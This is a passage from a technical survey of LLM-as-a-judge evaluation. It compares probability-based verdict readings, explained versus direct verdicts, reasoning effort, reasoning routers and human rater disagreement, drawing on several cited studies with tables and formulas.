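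Combining runs by majority vote has the same weakness as the mode, because votes of 11 to 9 and 20 to 0 give the same result. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) raises this objection and proposes a calibration method that uses the full vote counts, including ties.

None of this guarantees that the probabilities behind a direct verdict are reliable. Because the prompt is different, they may not match the probabilities you would get by averaging over all the explanations the judge might write. A judge that can't do the bookshop addition in one step might put 0.9 on a score of 9. An explanation written before the verdict may remove uncertainty that a direct verdict would preserve, whether or not it leads to the right score.

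### Four judges with and without an explanation

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the specialist judge Prometheus-2-7B) in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scored a single response on a scale from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it was given two responses and scored each. In pairwise ranking, it only picked the better of the two. For both pairwise formats, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the outputs.

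They tested every format both with a direct verdict and with a brief explanation before the verdict. They took a judgment from each distribution using its mode and, separately, its mean, and counted a tie as half right. The test cases were the RewardBench pairs and the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons on which the human raters were unanimous.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases, where a case is one combination of judge, format and prompt, tested on MT-Bench or on one of RewardBench's four categories. In the two scoring formats, direct verdicts beat explained ones in 30 of 40 cases when read by the mean and in 26 of 40 when read by the mode.

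The table gives accuracy in per cent for pointwise scoring on RewardBench.

| Judge | Mode, explained | Mode, direct | Mean, explained | Mean, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average when the score was the mean of the judge's probability distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode. So a user who sees only the printed score has little to gain from dropping the explanation, and would have lost about a point with GPT-4o.

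The distributions narrowed, consistent with the argument. On a scale converted to 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. On the original scale of 1 to 9, it dropped from about 0.8 points to 0.3. In pairwise ranking, it dropped from 0.065 to 0.002, so GPT-4o put nearly all its probability on one response after writing an explanation.

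Wang and colleagues attribute the small models' losses in pointwise scoring to this narrowing. Narrowing alone can't explain them, because GPT-4o's distribution narrowed more than Llama's, whose standard deviation fell from 0.101 to 0.060, yet explaining first lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.6 points and Llama's by 6.6. GPT-4o's explanations, unlike Llama's, were probably good enough to make up for most of the lost information. Across the ten scoring cases for GPT-4o, the direct verdict did better in six, worse in three and the same in one, mostly by small margins. For a strong judge, this is better evidence that a short explanation is unnecessary than that it is harmful.

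These results seem to conflict with the Qwen3 experiments, but the two studies tested different things. Reasoning mode raised Qwen3's accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and coding cases by 19 points, whereas Llama's pointwise accuracy on the same category was 81.9% with a direct verdict and 70.2% with an explanation, both read by the mean. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation from models that have no reasoning mode, and a few sentences leave little room to check a proof or trace a program. They also generated only one explanation per verdict, always picking the most likely token, so their comparison doesn't show whether a direct verdict would beat an average over many explanations.

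### Ties and calibration

Most of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from breaking ties. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, GPT-4o's direct scores had the same mode for both responses in 17% of pairs, and Llama's did in 35%. The mean picked the better response in 72% of those pairs for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, whereas a tie counts as 50%. For Llama, breaking ties adds 0.35 × 19 = 6.7 points, nearly all of the increase from 72.2% with the mode to 79.3% with the mean.

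A finer scale doesn't fix the mode's problem with ties. When Wang and colleagues switched to scores from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20% of pairs and the mode's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%, probably because the judge kept giving the same few round numbers. With the mean rounded to the nearest whole score, ties fell from 16% to 3% and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.5%.

Breaking ties helps only when the judge's probabilities favor the better response. On Chat Hard, Mistral-7B's pairwise rankings after an explanation were 51.0% accurate using the mode and 39.3% accurate using the mean. The mode probably produced many ties, each counted as half right, and the mean turned most of them into errors.

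Wang and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which on RewardBench equals the Brier score. The table shows it for direct verdicts in pointwise scoring. For MT-Bench, the target is the average of the human votes, so contested comparisons count too.

| Reading | GPT-4o, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama, RewardBench | Llama, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.118 | 0.145 | 0.192 | 0.142 |
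| Rounded mean | 0.109 | 0.146 | 0.186 | 0.145 |
| Mean | 0.102 | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Risk-averse mean | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.152 | 0.102 |
| Probability of superiority | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.161 | 0.110 |

(A judge that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25 on RewardBench.)

The mode does badly here because it allows confidence levels of only 0, 0.5 and 1. Every wrong verdict that isn't a tie gets the maximum penalty. Replacing the mode with the mean cut the error by 14% to 33%. Some of that reduction reflects higher accuracy, since the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

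The risk-averse mean lowers each response's score by a measure of how far it might fall below the mean. A response that might deserve a very low score therefore loses to a safer one with the same mean. The risk-averse mean did better than the ordinary mean in all four columns, but by at most 0.003.

With the finer scale of 99 scores, GPT-4o's rounded mean became more accurate but less well calibrated, and its squared error on RewardBench rose from 0.109 to 0.127. There were fewer ties, so more verdicts counted as fully confident, including wrong ones. A user who needs only a winner can still round the mean, but one who needs a confidence figure should keep it unrounded.

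### Small judges that have to choose

The strongest evidence against direct verdicts in the same study comes from pairwise ranking. The table gives accuracy in per cent when verdicts are read by the mean, with RewardBench first and MT-Bench second.

| Judge | Ranking, explained | Ranking, direct | Pairwise scoring, direct | Pointwise scoring, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 / 87.3 | 90.5 / 85.9 | 87.6 / 86.8 | 88.0 / 83.2 |
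| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 / 80.0 | 68.6 / 76.5 | 76.8 / 81.2 | 79.3 / 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 / 73.5 | 59.1 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 80.4 | 72.1 / 74.0 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 / 75.4 | 48.8 / 33.4 | 70.8 / 80.9 | 75.2 / 81.6 |

When they didn't write an explanation, all three small judges got worse at picking the better response. Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues think comparing two responses demands a more capable judge, so a small model gains more from reasoning than it loses in distributional information.

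That is plausible for Llama and Mistral, but a judge that merely found the task too hard would score about 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Prometheus scored 33.4%, so it must have been systematically favouring the worse response, which looks more like a failure to handle the prompt without an explanation. Using the mean lowered its score further, since the mode scored 43.0% on the same verdicts.

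Having the small judges score both responses in one prompt avoids the problem. Their direct verdicts in this format were more accurate on both benchmarks than their explained rankings. Wang and colleagues suggest that giving each response its own score works as a small reasoning step. Mistral gained about 7 points on each benchmark this way, without writing an explanation. GPT-4o didn't need this format, and its most accurate result on RewardBench came from direct ranking.

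### Scores that contradict the judge's own comparisons

Using only the printed score can also make a judge appear to contradict itself. It may give one response a 4 and another a 3, then prefer the second when it compares the two directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a "conflict ratio", the share of pairs for which the scores and the comparison disagree. Equal scores count as a conflict if the comparison produces a winner.

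Their remedy starts with a finer scale, such as 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5. It then normalises the probabilities of the valid scores to add up to 1, takes the mean of the score distribution and converts it back to the original scale. Without normalisation, a judge that puts 0.8 on a score of 7 and 0.2 on a word such as "Score" would give the response a weighted total of 5.6 instead of 7 because of how the judge formats its output.

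The test cases were 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The table shows the conflict ratio in per cent.

| Judge | Printed score | Weighted as in G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 23.2 | 22.6 |

Most of the improvement came from using the probabilities at all. TrustJudge's refinements reduced the inconsistency by at most another 1.6 points. Even then, GPT-4o's scores conflicted with its comparisons in more than a fifth of pairs, so lost detail in the scores explains only part of the inconsistency.

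Wang, Song and colleagues also prove that two different distributions can have the same printed score but different means, as in the example of 7.4 and 6.6. The mean loses information too. A judge that splits its probability equally between 6 and 8 has the same mean as one that puts it all on 7, and only the spread distinguishes them.

They treat pairwise comparisons in a similar way. The usual practice is to show the pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts differ. TrustJudge adds up the probabilities instead:

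$$m[k] = p_1[k] + p_2[-k]$$

where k is 1 if the first response wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 for a tie. The minus sign is there because the responses have traded places in the second run. Suppose the judge gives A 0.55 and B 0.40 in one order, then A 0.30 and B 0.60 in the other. The usual rule records a tie. The sums are 0.85 for A and 1.00 for B, so TrustJudge picks B.

This made GPT-4o's preferences more coherent. The researchers checked sets of four responses for loops, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and for inconsistent ties, where A equals B and B equals C but A doesn't equal C. The share of sets with either violation fell from 11.7% to 2.8%. Most of the original violations involved ties, so a method that produces fewer ties was bound to reduce them. Agreement with the reference comparisons also rose, from 78.7% to 81.5%, but this measure favours breaking ties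 too, because a tie counts as wrong whenever one response is better.

Wang, Song and colleagues put the finer scores to a stronger test by using them to choose training examples for two models. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Llama-3.1-8B won 24.2% of comparisons when its training examples were chosen with the probability-based 100-point scores, and 20.9% when they were chosen with printed 5-point scores. Qwen2.5-7B won 18.8% and 15.1%, respectively. When the researchers corrected for answer length, the advantage shrank to between 1 and 2 percentage points, so longer answers explain some of it.

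Wang, Song and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason at length. Its printed scores conflicted with its comparisons in 58.8% of pairs, about twice the rate of the ordinary model, and using the probabilities reduced this only to 49.3%. They suspect that training on mathematics had damaged its ability to judge. This is one small model from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current reasoning models, but it shows that training a model to reason does not always make it a more consistent judge.

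### Getting hold of the probabilities

Using the mean requires token probabilities, but some providers return only text, and others may return probabilities for only some tokens. OpenAI's interface gave Wang, Zhang and Choi the 20 most likely tokens, which covers a 9-point scale but can cut off part of a 99-point scale. A user who runs a model with downloadable weights can read every probability.

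If the service returns only text, the user can request the same direct verdict many times at a sampling temperature of 1 and count how often each score appears, as Liu and colleagues did with 20 replies from GPT-4. In the example of 7.4 and 6.6, each response's scores have a standard deviation of 0.49. With 20 replies per response, the estimated difference of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.15, which is small enough to tell the two apart. Each reply is a single token, so the model generates far less text than it would for 20 explanations, although it may have to process the prompt every time.

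Reading a direct verdict as probabilities doesn't work for models that always reason before they reply. With those models, the user has to sample the reasoning repeatedly to find out how much the verdict varies.

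## Which tasks and which judge models gain from reasoning

If the arguments so far are right, reasoning should help a judge most when it has to work something out, such as a sum or the output of a program, and least when the verdict is a matter of degree. Studies from 2025 and 2026 that vary the task, the judge or the amount of reasoning mostly fit this pattern, but in several of them the choice of model or the wording of the prompt mattered as much as the task.

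### Mathematics and code compared with safety and knowledge

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, using cases from JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. These covered more kinds of task than the study by Jayarao and colleagues, which also used Qwen3 models. Accuracy rose most in mathematics and code, both overall and per extra token. Reasoning helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

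The table gives accuracy in per cent over all tasks. The last column shows the number of tokens used with reasoning on, relative to reasoning off.

| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Relative tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.0 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.0 | 86.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.2 | 87.9 | 6.4 |

Zhang and colleagues say that larger judges have less to gain from reasoning because they get more cases right without it. These totals only partly support that, since the 8B model gained more than the 4B model.

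In the "reasoning off" condition, the prompt still asks the judge for a short explanation before its verdict. The study therefore compares long reasoning with short explanations, and it can't show how much either one improves on a verdict of "A" or "B" alone.

Zhang and colleagues describe three patterns, with a case for each. Reasoning helps when the verdict depends on a check that the judge can carry out. One JudgeBench problem turns on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. With reasoning off, the judge preferred Response B for its detailed explanation, although B had miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning on, it did the calculation and chose A:

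$$\left\lfloor \tfrac{50}{7} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \tfrac{50}{49} \right\rfloor = 7 + 1 = 8$$

(Seven of the numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor.)

A judge doesn't need to reason when the better response is obvious. In one example, two responses explained why Mars looks red, one naming iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning, so reasoning only used more compute.

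Reasoning can also make the judge choose the worse response. In a multiple-choice question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the judge chose the better response with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it criticised that response on which arm to examine and which tuning fork to use, and chose the other one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to irrelevant considerations. But the judge had also picked the wrong answer to the medical question, and reasoning can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Its correct verdict with reasoning off had weak grounds too, because it favoured the better response for being more detailed and for committing to a single answer.

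In this study, 308 of the 620 JudgeBench cases are knowledge questions. The average over the whole benchmark therefore understates how much reasoning helps when grading mathematics and overstates how much it helps when grading factual answers.

### Translations and summaries

Grading a translation or a summary involves fewer steps that a judge can check. In *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary models of similar size or origin on both tasks. Each cell below gives the reasoning model's correlation with human scores, followed by its ordinary counterpart's. "Consistency" means that the article supports the summary.

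| Reasoning model / ordinary model | English–German | Chinese–English | SummEval average | SummEval consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) / GPT-4o-mini | 0.577 / 0.410 | 0.568 / 0.487 | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.242 / 0.430 |
| DeepSeek-R1 / DeepSeek-V3 | 0.364 / 0.490 | 0.441 / 0.512 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.565 / 0.331 |
| R1-Qwen-32B / Qwen2.5-32B | 0.388 / 0.521 | 0.465 / 0.519 | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.540 / 0.449 |
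| R1-Llama-70B / Llama-3.3-70B | 0.421 / 0.590 | 0.451 / 0.522 | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.228 / 0.293 |
| R1-Llama-8B / Llama-3.1-8B | 0.310 / 0.476 | 0.410 / 0.421 | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.251 / 0.312 |

(The last three reasoning models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1.)

All five reasoning models have a lower SummEval average than their non-reasoning counterparts, and only o3-mini does better than its counterpart on these two translation pairs. On a third pair, Hebrew to English, GPT-4o-mini scores slightly higher than o3-mini.

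If reasoning helps with factual checks, it should help judges assess consistency, the quality closest to a factual check. Only two of the five judges improved, DeepSeek-R1 by a great deal and R1-Qwen-32B by a fair amount. The other three got worse, o3-mini most of all.

These pairs differ in more than whether the model reasons. DeepSeek-R1 had extra training in mathematics, code and logic, which may have made it worse at judging summaries regardless of how much it reasons. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, so treating them as counterparts is Larionov and colleagues' assumption. The translation prompt also tells every judge to list the errors before scoring, so even the ordinary models wrote an analysis. All of these models are now old. Larionov and colleagues point out that a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off would give a cleaner test.

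Zhang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-trained reasoning version on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The reasoning model picked the better response 79.9% of the time, and the ordinary model 67.3%. On summaries and translations, the ordinary model was the better judge, so the effect of the extra training depended on the task.

### Easy and close comparisons

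Difficulty also matters, although the best evidence is about consistency rather than accuracy. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 650 questions with six answers each. Judges compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders and could declare ties. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy set, and all from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the hard set.

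Thirteen judges were each run with a prompt that asks for an explanation and again with one that forbids it. For six of them, the table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge contradicted itself when the order within the pair changed.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, direct | Hard, explained | Hard, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
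| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On the easy set, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent when they didn't explain their judgments. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that weak judges need the explanation while some of the strongest do not. Llama-3.1-8B fits that interpretation, and so do the small judges in Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments that got worse at choosing between responses without an explanation. But GPT-4o-mini, also a weak judge, did better on both sets without explaining.

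The oddest result was on mathematics questions, where removing the explanation made twelve of the thirteen judges less consistent on easy pairs but nine of them more consistent on hard pairs. The drop on easy pairs is what one would expect if reasoning helps. Ties may explain the gain on hard pairs. When one capable model writes all six answers to a mathematics problem, many of them probably reach the same result, and a judge that replies "tie" in both orders counts as perfectly consistent. A judge that has to write an explanation may look for differences in presentation and prefer one answer because of them. If so, the direct verdicts were more sensible as well as more consistent, but a judge that replied "tie" without comparing the answers would get the same score.

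Among the thirteen judges, those that contradicted themselves more often also tended to make more errors on questions with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is a good reason to use self-contradiction to choose a model, but it doesn't show that a prompt change that makes one judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

### What the prompt tells the judge to do

The prompt strongly affects whether a judge uses its reasoning well. The clearest demonstration comes from medicine, where some clinics use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The software's most common fault is leaving things out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a known fact from complete notes and asked judges to score both versions against the transcript.

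Their measure is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the incomplete note the lower score. Ties count as half, so guessing scores 0.5. This tests verifiable correctness, since the researchers knew which fact was missing. The table covers 131 pairs and one judge model from OpenAI's GPT family.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for one score for accuracy and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
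| The same, plus a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Written by the researchers, with eight worked examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Written by an automatic prompt optimiser | 0.546 | 0.669 |

Reasoning raised the score by 0.123 with the optimiser's prompt and by 0.013 with the researchers' own, and the second gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The optimiser's prompt tells the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The judge had little room to do this without reasoning, when its reply was limited to 1,024 tokens instead of the 12,000 allowed with reasoning. Only the larger differences are reliable, because some results rest on a single run and the plain prompt without reasoning varied from 0.508 to 0.603 over three runs.

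The optimiser's prompt became usable when the judge had room to reason. With reasoning, the judge gave 10 out of 10 to nearly every complete note, so a clinic could flag any note that scored lower. On this set, a majority vote over three runs flagged 32% of the incomplete notes and 2% of the complete ones. Without reasoning, the best threshold flagged 10% of the incomplete notes and nearly as large a share of the complete ones.

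Fox and colleagues got better results by dividing the task. One model call extracted the facts from the transcript, and the judge then checked whether the note contained each one. This scored 0.786 with no reasoning at the checking step. The best judge that gave a single score had both a fact list and high reasoning effort, but it reached only 0.699 and cost about three times as much as the checking step. Their explanation is that a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to examine, however long it reasons. Neither approach worked when the note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed only one of the statements. In those cases, every prompt in the table scored between 0.495 and 0.546 with reasoning.

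The form of the reasoning matters in mathematics as well. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) compares prompts on two sets of human-graded competition solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. Letting the judge reason freely before scoring did not significantly change its agreement with the human grades and often made its scores less consistent. When the prompt prescribed a structure for the reasoning, agreement recovered and was often better than with no written reasoning. The pattern was clearest in models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

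A difference in tasks could explain why this seems to conflict with Qwen3's large gains in mathematics. When a judge chooses between a correct and an incorrect answer, a single calculation can show which is correct. When it grades a long solution, it also has to decide how many marks to deduct for a gap in the argument, which it can't calculate. Free reasoning lets the judge set a new standard for each solution.

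Feng and colleagues found evidence that judges' standards shift between pairwise comparisons. Judges that wrote one rubric per question and applied it to all 15 pairs of answers contradicted themselves 16% less than judges that started afresh on every pair.

More elaborate procedures do not reliably help. Feng and colleagues also tested ChatEval, in which several copies of a model take on different roles and debate the verdict. On the easy set, Qwen3-4B's self-contradictions rose from 12.9% to 33.4% of pairs. On the hard set, Qwen3-30B contradicted itself on 64.9% of pairs when it gave direct verdicts and 51.8% with debate, but only 41.3% with a single ordinary explanation. In one debate, a copy of the model falsely claimed that the Chicxulub asteroid impact had produced no tektites (glassy fragments of melted rock). The other copies accepted this, and the group chose the wrong response.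 Debate also did worse than simpler prompts in *Rethinking LLM Judges*.

### How much reasoning is enough

Many models let the user set the reasoning effort, and four studies report the effects of raising it. The table compares the lowest and highest settings each study tried. The measures differ from row to row, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Judge | Task and measure | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
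|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proofs, pass/fail agreement | 0.840 (default) | 0.840 (high) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proofs, pass/fail agreement | 0.72 (minimal) | 0.84 (extra high) |
| o3-mini | English–German translation, correlation | 0.471 (low) | 0.577 (high) |
| o3-mini | Summaries, average correlation | 0.335 (low) | 0.337 (high) |
| GPT-family judge | Clinical notes, plain prompt, pairs in the right order | 0.570 (none) | 0.670 (high) |

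The two rows on proofs come from Grayzel (2026), *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*. The judge reads an Olympiad problem, a correct solution and a candidate's proof, and returns a score. A score of at least 6 out of 7 is a pass.

Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at its default setting and 10,400 at its high setting. Ten of its 200 decisions changed, but the improvements and new mistakes cancelled out, and the cost rose from about $7 to $29. This is good evidence that a strong judge can stop benefiting from more reasoning. The comparison doesn't show whether such a judge could do without reasoning, because even the default setting produced more than a thousand words of it per proof.

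GPT-OSS-120B, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, was far more sensitive to reasoning effort. Its 0.72 at minimal effort was only slightly better than the 0.685 a judge would score by failing every proof, since by Grayzel's counts 63 of the 200 proofs in that sample deserved a pass. The rise to 0.84 is well beyond chance variation, since four runs at the highest setting, on a different sample, ranged from 0.829 to 0.875. Feng and colleagues used the same model to compare answers and saw its consistency improve only slightly as effort rose from low to high, so how much it gains from reasoning also depends on the task.

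The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the task for o3-mini, within a single study. Each increase in effort improved its grading of English–German translations, from 0.471 to 0.517 to 0.577, but its grading of summaries barely changed. Users therefore need to test a few effort settings on their own task. A sample of 200 cases is enough to detect a difference as large as GPT-OSS-120B's, but not one of two or three points.

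The length of a judge's reasoning on a single case is a poor guide to whether its verdict is right. Larionov and colleagues found that o3-mini at high effort wrote more when it gave a translation a low score, with a correlation of −0.47 between length and score. The correlation between length and the size of the judge's error was only −0.12, so length explained less than 2% of the variation in error.

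### Checking that a judge did not reason

All these comparisons need a condition in which the judge does not reason, and an instruction to that effect may not be enough. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models often go on reasoning after a prompt tells them not to. This makes reasoning look less useful than it is. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy by g, and the judge reasons anyway in a share q of the cases where it shouldn't. If those cases are typical, the experiment measures

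$$\text{measured gain} = (1 - q)\,g$$

If the true gain from reasoning is 10 points but the judge also reasons in 40% of the verdicts meant to be direct, the measured gain is 6 points. The measured gain is even smaller if the judge reasons mainly in the cases where reasoning helps.

Several of the results above have this weakness to some degree. Feng and colleagues' direct prompt forbids an explanation, but DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they reply even when told not to explain. For those two judges, the experiment removed only the visible explanation, so the small change in Gemini 2.5 Pro's consistency is weak evidence about the value of reasoning. *Rethinking LLM Judges* has the same problem with DeepSeek-R1, which probably still reasoned when prompted without chain of thought.

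Sometimes the user can't turn reasoning off. When Fox and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with a Gemini model, the service rejected the no-reasoning setting, so they couldn't separate the effect of the new model from that of reasoning.

The simplest way to check whether a judge has reasoned is to count its output tokens, including any hidden reasoning tokens that the provider reports. A verdict such as "A" needs only a few tokens, so if the average is in the hundreds, the judge has written more than a verdict and may have been reasoning. Where the reply is visible, it also helps to confirm that it begins with the verdict. Limiting the reply's length is a weaker safeguard unless the limit is very tight, since even 1,024 tokens leave room for several paragraphs.

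### Sending only some cases to reasoning

If reasoning helps on some cases and is wasted or harmful on others, a user could apply it selectively. By Jayarao and colleagues' figures for Chat Hard, a perfect router (a program that always picks the better mode) would raise their 4B judge's accuracy from 78.8% with reasoning always on to 82.8% with reasoning on only 22.5% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues trained a real router, called RACER. It is a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of the question and the two responses and chooses a mode before the judge starts. To train it, they ran the judge in both modes on thousands of pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router π then solves

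$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

where r is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, c is the cost relative to judging with reasoning off, and C is the user's budget.

The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the ordinary judge and its R1-trained version as the reasoning judge. In the random column, the same share of cases goes to the reasoning judge, but the cases are chosen at random. That share follows from the cost of the random choice.

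| Budget | Share sent to reasoning | Cost with router | Accuracy with router | Accuracy at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0% | 1.00 | 67.3% | – |
| 2 | 46% | 2.05 | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 69% | 2.89 | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Reasoning on every case | 100% | 4.12 | 79.9% | – |

The router used reasoning on fewer than half of the cases and came within about half a point of the accuracy of reasoning on all of them, at half the cost. With a budget of 3, it was more accurate than reasoning on every case, which is possible because reasoning makes some correct verdicts wrong. The cases it chose at a budget of 2 were also cheaper than average, since a random selection of the same size cost 2.44.

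The saving depends on training data that resemble the cases to come. Zhang and colleagues trained one router on safety prompts, where reasoning used 3.4 times the tokens, and tested it on a set where it used 4.7 times. A router that has learned from cheap cases can overspend on expensive ones. Their remedy is to train for an unfavourable mix of cases. It gives each training case i a weight proportional to

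$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\bar{r} - r_i}{\tau}\right) \text{ for accuracy} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exp\!\left(\frac{c_i - \bar{c}}{\tau}\right) \text{ for cost}$$

where the bars denote averages and τ sets how cautious the router is. At τ = 1, a case that the judge got wrong counts 2.7 times as much as one it got right. In the test with safety prompts, the version with cautious cost estimates stayed within budget but gave up some accuracy.

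Simpler routers do nearly as well. For the Qwen3-4B judge, averaged over the three benchmarks, RACER reached 85.8% at a cost of 3.4, while a method that looks up the most similar training cases reached 84.1% at a cost of 2.5. A user who already knows which cases are mathematics or code might not need a trained router and could turn reasoning on for just those cases, although none of these studies tested that rule.

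Letting the judge decide when to reason does not work, at least with these models. Zhang and colleagues showed each Qwen3 judge the question and both responses and asked whether it needed its reasoning mode to choose between them. All three sizes answered yes in more than 99% of cases, so the extra call avoided almost no reasoning.

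## Matching one verdict or the spread of human opinion

Reasoning helps a judge most when there is a right answer to work out. Many comparisons have no right answer, and people who read the same two responses choose differently. The judge can then try to predict either the majority's choice or the share of people who would choose each response, and doing well at one does not guarantee doing well at the other.

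Such disagreement is common even when everyone follows the same instructions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ratings of 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people scored each message from 0 to 4. When scoring how well a message described the change, all six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases. The highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart in 45 to 50% of cases, depending on the criterion.

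People may also weigh the same observations differently, and reading more carefully would not settle that kind of disagreement. In 21 disputed comparisons from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven raters agreed with each other 57.6% of the time on the better response but 92.8% of the time on its individual attributes.

### A judge on 60/40 splits

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the share of people who prefer a given response as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it. A majority label records only whether that probability is above or below one half.

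Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, 60% of people prefer Response A. The table compares four judges, each of which gives its own fixed probability for A on every pair. The last column is the judge's average Brier score when the outcome is one randomly chosen person's vote.

| Probability for A | Majority labels right | Error in the share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 40 points | 0.40 |
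| 0.6 | 100% | 0 points | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 50% (coin toss) | 10 points | 0.25 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 15 points | 0.26 |

The first judge gets every majority label right and has the worst estimate of the shares. A judge that knows nothing and always answers 50% is much closer. If p is the true share and q is the judge's probability, the average Brier score is

$$(q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

The second term, 0.24 here, comes from people's disagreement, and no judge can remove it.

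Calibration also depends on whether the target is the majority label or the spread of human opinion. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, point out that a judge with 100% confidence in the majority side of a 60/40 split has no calibration error when scored against the majority label. The same confidence is off by 40 percentage points if it is read as a forecast of how people will vote.

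A judge that always picks the majority side can also seem better than people. On these pairs it agrees with a random person 60% of the time, while two random people agree with each other only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. This may account for some of GPT-4's lead on MT-Bench, where it agreed with people slightly more often than they agreed with each other. For a fairer comparison, He and colleagues scored each person against the median of the other raters. By this measure, the best judges from the original studies fell below the human baseline overall on three software benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges.

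The majority label is unreliable when the split is close and the raters are few. If the true split is 60/40, five random raters will produce the wrong majority 32% of the time. Majority labels also changed in ChaosNLI, a dataset for which researchers collected 100 new votes on each of a selected set of older examples. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) reports that the label changed for 25% of the examples from one source and 32% from another.

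### What the reasoning text controls

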